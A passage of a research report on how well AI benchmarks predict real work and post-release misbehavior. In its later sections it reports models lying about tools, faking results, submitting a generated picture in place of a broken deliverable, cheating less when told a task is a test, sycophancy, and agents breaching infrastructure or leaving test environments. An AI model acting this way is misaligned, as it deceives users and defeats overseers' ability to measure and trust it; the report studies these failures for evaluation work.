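which runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. The second test could be almost useless or much better than the first. Both tests could also have no correlation with the job at all and still agree with each other at 0.9, for example because both reward skill at exam questions that the job never requires.

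Agreement between benchmarks on how models rank also doesn't show whether any model is good enough. In Hong's trial, neither of the two leaders on Epoch's index met the standard for employees. Zhu likewise leaves open whether scores on the economic benchmarks predict professional work. Finding out which tests do requires comparing their scores with performance on that work.

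## Which tests predict how well models do real work

Few researchers have measured the same models on both a test and real work, and most of them studied between one and five models. That is too few to show how well a test ranks models, but enough to show how far a score can overstate the useful work a model does, and often whether the model, its users or the scoring causes the gap.

### Two trials with software developers

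METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks and forbade it on the rest. Both the developers and outside experts expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

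*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) recounts that the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes, but it actually took them 71. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code that the AI produced and spent 9% of their time cleaning it up. The slowdown therefore probably came partly from the model, whose code often wasn't good enough, and partly from users who misjudged when it would help.

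METR notes that leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Anyone who used those scores to predict time saved would have been wrong, because people in the trial took longer with AI tools. However, the trial only measured the effect of having AI tools. It didn't compare different models, or a well-known test with an obscure one, so it can't show which benchmark would have picked the most helpful model.

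METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. AI may have had no effect on either group, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

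METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

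Missing tasks could hide a large effect. If developers held back three tasks in ten, AI would have halved the time on those three, and all ten take equally long without AI, then a measured time saving of 4% on the other seven would mean a saving of about 18% across all ten. METR thinks developers probably got faster between early 2025 and early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. SWE-bench Verified scores also rose over that period, so the benchmark may have been right about the direction of change, but almost any coding test would have been too.

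Surveys can't easily fill the gap. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had helped them produce 1.3 times as much value in March 2025. The first trial was under way then, and it found that AI slowed developers down even though they thought it had sped them up. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

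### Code that passes the tests but not the review

How long a developer takes depends on much besides the model. In a separate study, METR examined only the scoring, by asking whether the maintainers of a software project would accept code that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

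Averaged over the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the automatic tests, and maintainers would have merged about 21%. Dividing the 21% by 0.68, the rate observed among 47 changes, raises it to about 31% and leaves a gap of roughly 24 points. With only 47 changes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 18 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

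Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The tests seem to reject good changes less often than they accept bad ones. When the maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid fix, although OpenAI's audit had found many overly strict tests among the hardest problems.

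The benchmark also overstated one upgrade and understated another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 passing changes in the sample and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Most of the improvement came from turning failures into working code of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing changes than Opus 4, although its code was noticeably better. GPT-5 had 61 passing changes, about the same as Opus 4, but its code was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

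This is good evidence about one famous benchmark scored two ways, but METR did not compare it with an obscure test. METR also gave each model a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected changes and doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

### Medical advice and the people who ask for it

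A medical trial provides the clearest comparison of two kinds of test against the same human outcome. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms at home. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

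When given a whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in less than 34.5%. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for participants using them. The control group did about as well as those participants on the level of care and significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right.

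| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also failed to pick out the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were right, compared with about 39% of those participants listed at the end, which is barely better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

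The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two kinds of test would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a famous benchmark made from medical licensing exams. They took 236 of its questions on the conditions in the scenarios. A model's accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well participants using that model did on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% but participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

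In the other test, which was much more like real use, GPT-4o played the patient and chatted with each model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, so they also did better than people. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients' answers also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong about the level of care, while real participants' answers varied.

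Neither test predicted the results with real users, although the simulation was slightly informative about the level of care. MedQA's poor prediction may be partly noise, since one scenario had only six matching questions. Both comparisons concern which scenarios people would find hard, not which model would help them most. The trial included only three models, which is hardly enough to test a ranking of them. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

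The scenarios were new, so the models can't have memorized them, and participants received the same ones. Using new questions on the right subject therefore did not prevent a 60-point gap. A test also needs to include whatever is likely to go wrong in use, which here was the conversation. This supports the view that a test's resemblance to real use matters more than how well known it is, but it also shows how easily a test can seem realistic while leaving out what is likely to go wrong.

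### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, built Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs and on average finished with more money than a human player, though some runs failed.

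Later that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The loss came from the model's poor judgment, which the original benchmark hadn't exposed because its simulated customers responded to prices by formula and couldn't haggle.

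This is one shop run by one model, which wasn't the model that did best in the simulation. It shows that a simulated profit didn't guarantee a real one, but one shop isn't enough to tell whether Vending-Bench ranks models in the right order. Nobody checked whether Vending-Bench predicted the shop's results better than a more famous test did.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance site Upwork. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge that the AI's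 work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

The index is realistic, and most of it is secret because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private. It started as a low-profile evaluation, but developers now quote it.

| Date published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
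| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise reflects better conditions for the agents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent in the July results had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. These conditions resemble how a company might use an agent, but they make it hard to say how much of the increase came from the models.

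The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's July score as 16.1% instead. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, which probably explains the difference. A score of 16.1% fits 35 successes in 218 projects, and 15.8% fits 38 in 240. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6% and still led.

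#### How its ranking compares with other tests

Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists index scores for four models alongside their scores on other tests. The last column below gives each test's rank correlation with the index.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 17.9% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 0.8 |
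| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 0.8 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 44.8% | 0.8 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 0.4 |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% | 27.6% | 1.0 |

Four models can prove little about which tests predict freelance work. In this sample, a robotics simulation appears to predict it perfectly and a test of office work appears to predict it worst. The index scores correspond to 99, 51, 50 and 43 successful projects out of 240. For scores near 20%, a gap must be about 7 points to be statistically significant, so the three lower models are effectively tied.

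Fable 5.2 leads on Humanity's Last Exam and on all five of the other tests, so a buyer who only wanted the best of the four models would have chosen correctly from the exam. But that buyer would not have guessed the size of the difference, because Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 6.5 points on the exam and completed nearly twice as many freelance projects. The scoring method can matter too, since Opus 5.5 leads AA-Briefcase when that test is scored by head-to-head comparisons.

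The July results also don't show whether famous or obscure tests better predict how well models do real work. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The two models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Verified, a discredited public test, and in the reverse order on CAISI's secret PortBench. But a difference of five projects could easily be due to chance.

#### Why similar tests give different levels

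GDPval also compares AI work with that of professionals, but GPT-5.2 scored much higher on it than on the Remote Labor Index. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the model matched or beat human workers on 74.9% of GDPval's tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, it scored 2.5%. The two results may come from different settings of the model, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as types of work common to many professions, such as writing and web research. The projects in their index take people more than twice as long as those in earlier benchmarks and often require design, audio or video work.

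Both tests can fairly be called realistic, but one would give a company an estimate 30 times higher than the other for the share of its work a model could do. The company would have to work out which test's tasks are more like its own.

Perrett and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Codex on a third kind of professional task, a 2016 statistics contest whose entrants had kept their code private. They gave the model the contest's instructions and had it write 20 separate programs. Three didn't run, eight did about as well as the contest's middling human experts, and none matched the best. Two made average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. This obscure test revealed failures that GDPval's success rate wouldn't show, but it covered only one model and one type of analysis, and the researchers didn't compare its results with those of any real deployment.

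Even within the index, a model's score depends on the judge. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it ranked the models much as people had, with a correlation of 0.90. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. Its rates had been accurate for the older models that the researchers used to calibrate it. In one case, GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, and it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the defect.

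METR's time horizon is another famous measure that doesn't apply to the projects on the index. It is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is true of much software work, but on the index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Current models can take minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs that take people less time, such as transcribing music.

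The index is still a test and doesn't record what agents earn. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on it to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out projects that required dealing with other people. That makes the scoring fairer, but things went wrong in the medical trial and the office shop when dealing with people. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean a company could hand over 41.3% of its freelance work.

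### A private test with a commercial owner

Cursor sells a coding tool that runs most of the leading models as well as its own, Composer. The company can see which models developers keep using and which they abandon, so it is unusually well placed to check a test against real use. Its in-house benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' sessions with AI agents.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that public benchmarks correlate only loosely with how useful a model is, because their tasks are too narrow and too precisely described, their questions leak, and their scoring ignores readability, cost and how the agent behaves. Tasks in CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, are larger and vaguer. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is only 390 characters long. In one task, an engineer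 complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to search logs full of irrelevant warnings to find the cause, which is a bug in another tool.

If public tests predict real work as poorly as Cursor suggests, the company's own test, CursorBench, should rank models quite differently. Cursor scored ten models on CursorBench and two public tests.

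| Model | CursorBench rank | SWE-bench Multilingual rank | Terminal-Bench rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Composer 1.5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Composer 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

CursorBench, a private test, has a rank correlation of 0.87 with SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.88 with Terminal-Bench, while the two public tests have a correlation of only 0.77 with each other. This pattern would be expected if all three mostly measure the same general coding ability and CursorBench measures it with less noise. However, the ten models vary widely in ability, and the differences between these correlations could be chance.

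Cursor's own model, Composer 2, changes rank the most between CursorBench and the public SWE-bench Multilingual, from second to fifth. Without the three Composer models, the correlation between the two tests rises to 0.93.

Cursor built Composer 2 by giving Kimi K2.5 a lot of extra training in an environment that imitates Cursor's product as closely as possible. Composer 2 scored higher than Kimi by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The ten models' scores vary more on CursorBench, but Composer 2's gain there is still the largest when measured in standard deviations of those scores, at 2.6 compared with 1.8 on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor's customers may well benefit from a model that specializes in the way they work. Some of the gain could also be specific to the test, because Cursor designs its training with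 the same kind of task in mind.

The evidence that CursorBench matches live results is mostly testimony. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* says that Cursor's evaluation team built the benchmark after noticing that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Nate Schmidt, who maintains the benchmark, found that Fable 5, which set a record of 72.9%, also needed much less supervision in his own work. Anthropic gives no figures for how developers received each model. It calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because Cursor supports every major model, but Cursor also sells one of the competing models, and Anthropic was advertising Fable 5.

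CursorBench is no longer obscure either. Cursor publishes a leaderboard, which Epoch AI copies into its own collection of benchmarks, and AI companies now have a reason to care about their position on it. Cursor could test its claim by publishing each model's scores on CursorBench and the two public tests alongside how often programmers keep the model's code or switch to another model partway through a task. With ten or more models, this would directly compare famous and low-profile tests, which the other studies of real work don't do.

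## Which tests predict misbehavior and incidents

Unlike Cursor, OpenAI has published a comparison of test results with what happened after release, though it covers misbehavior rather than quality of work. Launch announcements leave out safety benchmarks, so nearly all tests of how often a model lies or helps with a crime are low-profile. These tests differ much more in how closely they resemble real use than in how well known they are.

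### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps for replaying past conversations through an unreleased model.

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
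3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every tracked behavior, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that show the behavior is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time, GPT-5.4 would get the same request, and a grader would check whether GPT-5.4 made up a search result.

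The team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. The conversations covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the team studied 20 behaviors, such as producing hateful content and lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly before the release in March 2026. It revised them on April 20, after improving the simulation, but did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts could not have been fitted to the results.

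The simulation was compared with two other ways of predicting misbehavior. The first was Challenging Prompts, an in-house test made of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports the test's results in system cards and uses them in launch decisions. The second was to assume that each behavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

### Forecasting the direction of change

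The simulation was good at forecasting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Three new releases and the nine kinds of prohibited content in Challenging Prompts gave 27 cases for comparing the two tests. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9, both little better than guessing.

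Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. The simulation was right on all three, but it forecast only one or two extremist replies per 100,000, so this may have been partly luck. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 predictions and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10, which is a much weaker result.

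Results on Challenging Prompts also tended to move together across kinds of content. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 they got worse for every kind except extremism, then with GPT-5.2 they improved for every kind except extremism. In real use, some kinds became more common at each release while others became less common. The prompts may mostly have measured how strict a model was overall, much as some safety tests mostly track capability.

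### Forecasting the rate

The simulation also forecast how often each behavior would occur. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The team converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates by fitting a line for each kind of content to the results of just three earlier models.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Challenging Prompts' forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
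|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. That forecast was 21 times too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about 3 times too low. The simulation's forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviors, and forecasts that are too low make a new model look safer than it is.

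To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay software. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team thinks the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this.

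OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between 60 forecasts and outcomes, on a logarithmic scale. That correlation overstates how well the simulation forecasts, because some behaviors are always far more common than others. Across the 20 rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with 0.87 for assuming no change.

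The simulation's predictions were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives most weight to large errors on common behaviors, so a few such errors determined the result. The simulation predicted lying about tools much better than the assumption did, but it was much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

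Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation beat a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those cases. Nobody knows before a release which behaviors will change that much.

The simulation's rates were closer to the outcomes than those from Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). But the team corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and it does not treat this result as confirmation. With the original forecasts, registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

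### What the comparison says about obscurity

Few other studies come as close to varying one property at a time. Both tests are in-house and use real ChatGPT conversations, and neither has published prompts. The main difference is that the simulation samples messages at random, while Challenging Prompts collects messages on which an earlier model failed. The simulation, which is more representative, predicted better. Challenging Prompts is also low-profile, so a low profile was not enough to make it a good predictor.

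Optimization pressure could still explain part of the difference. OpenAI's staff have a reason to improve models on a test that affects launches, even if few people outside the company follow it. The study included no headline benchmark, so it can't show whether a famous safety test would have done better or worse.

Williams and colleagues work for OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the study on the company's private conversations. The same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so any kind of lie they fail to detect would be missing from both. The team left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, where people may ask for different things.

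The method is also weak at measuring rare behaviors. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that try to provoke serious failures.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model, used to distinguish imitated sessions from real ones, at first labeled the imitation as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had access to the original session,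 the code and records of past tool use. The replay can therefore look realistic, but the study did not check its forecasts for the next coding model against later behavior.

### Why a secret test can still look like a test

Evaluation awareness can also make a test misleading. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. They separately checked how often the model, while doing the work, wrote in its reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

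| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME (public mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench (public coding) | 100% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
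| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 recognized the private tests almost as reliably as the public ones. Its explanations mentioned obvious signs such as exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". The format can reveal a test even when its questions are secret. The model also recognized SWE-bench's tasks, even though they come from real software projects.

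Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. On a test it classifies correctly 98.9% of the time, its measured misbehavior rate would be about 0.011%. In real use, where it misclassifies 5.4% of conversations as tests, the rate would be about 0.95%, or about 86 times as high. The simulation would also give about 0.95%.

This is an extreme case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, or may behave the same way even if it does. On AIME, GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about oversight. Recognition is a more serious problem for tests of honesty, where the model might behave well only because someone is watching. This experiment was also an easy case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older model's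 conversation might notice the difference in style.

A small experiment suggests that some newer models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot, a task designed to include a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

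Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the honeypot benchmark, a third of the rate for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. The benchmark was still under development, so Anthropic is unlikely to have trained on its tasks. But Fable 5.2 cheated on a Terminal-Bench task with accidental flaws, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. This obscure benchmark may therefore have made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it was. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

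### Replaying public conversations

If deployment simulation works because the conversations are representative, outsiders should be able to use it with public ones. The WildChat dataset contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which volunteers agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

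Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For each behavior, they ranked the models by how often it occurred in the WildChat replay and again by how often it occurred in real use. The average rank correlation over 18 behaviors was 0.57. For the six behaviors most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it gives those behaviors few chances to arise.

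The private conversations predicted better, but they were also newer and closer to what ChatGPT's users now ask, so secrecy itself may not have helped. The WildChat result shows that public material can be informative, at least while developers have little reason to optimize for it.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 count the replies with any problem. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The rankings correlated at 0.97, although one test uses everyday requests and the other is designed to provoke serious misconduct.

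Both may measure a general tendency to behave well in small and large matters. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case it is a weaker measure of serious misconduct than its scenarios suggest. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right. They also note that an OpenAI model judging other OpenAI models may favor them. This part of the study had no data on how the other companies' models behaved after release.

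### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each kind of test had shown before the launch.

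| Check before launch | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Did not track sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Informal testing by experienced staff | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |

Whether the tests were public or private made no obvious difference. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's automated tests included public ones, such as GPQA, and similar private ones. None of OpenAI's launch tests was designed to detect sycophancy, so accurate results could still give no warning of it. Public tests of sycophancy already existed, although one of them might not have caught this form.

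The user trial is a harder case for the view that tests are predictive because they resemble real use, since its participants were real users with their own requests. But a realistic setting doesn't help much if the score leaves out the harm. OpenAI scored the trial by thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use, and people often like replies that agree with them. The company had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an added signal in training the update. The trial therefore rewarded some of the same behavior as the training, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

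The update's system message (standing instructions to the model) may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a statement by Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, that the message used at launch had unintended effects. Tests that used a different message could have missed those effects.

Some informal testers had sensed a problem, but OpenAI launched the update because the other results were positive. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule its staff's impressions. OpenAI now says it should have paid more attention to those impressions, and that it will block launches over similar concerns even when other measures look good.

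But one correct warning doesn't show how reliable the testers are. They were worried about the model's tone and style but did not specifically name sycophancy, and OpenAI has not published how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers have doubts about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Then only 23% of their warnings would be right. Delaying a launch to investigate could still be worth it, but most delays would turn out to be unnecessary.

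OpenAI knew by the Sunday after the release that something was wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only in the full range of real use, and proposes finding them from how users respond. A deployment simulation might have revealed the sycophancy earlier, but only if OpenAI had written a grader for it or the search for new misbehavior had found it.

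### The agent incidents of 2026

Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents wrote to several websites in a separate case that the company acknowledged in 2026.

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach, but not from a test designed to predict it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal team observed related behavior in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

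On a test that OpenAI built after the breach, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A test that closely resembled customer use could therefore have given a reassuring result. That result might have been accurate for customers but badly wrong for the internal setting where the incident happened, in which OpenAI had switched off many safeguards. To forecast incidents, a developer also has to simulate its own use of its models.

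Earlier findings were more relevant to the websites case. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the agents' activity as another instance of misbehavior it had already documented in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". These low-profile findings had shown that such behavior was possible, but they had not forecast how often it would happen or what harm it would do.

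Other organizations had recorded similar behavior. METR collected agent incidents for an assessment in February and March 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the total as 44. In these incidents, agents faked results, acted against users' intentions or left their test environments, among other things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It draws mostly on what companies chose to publish, so the company with the most entries may simply be the most open.

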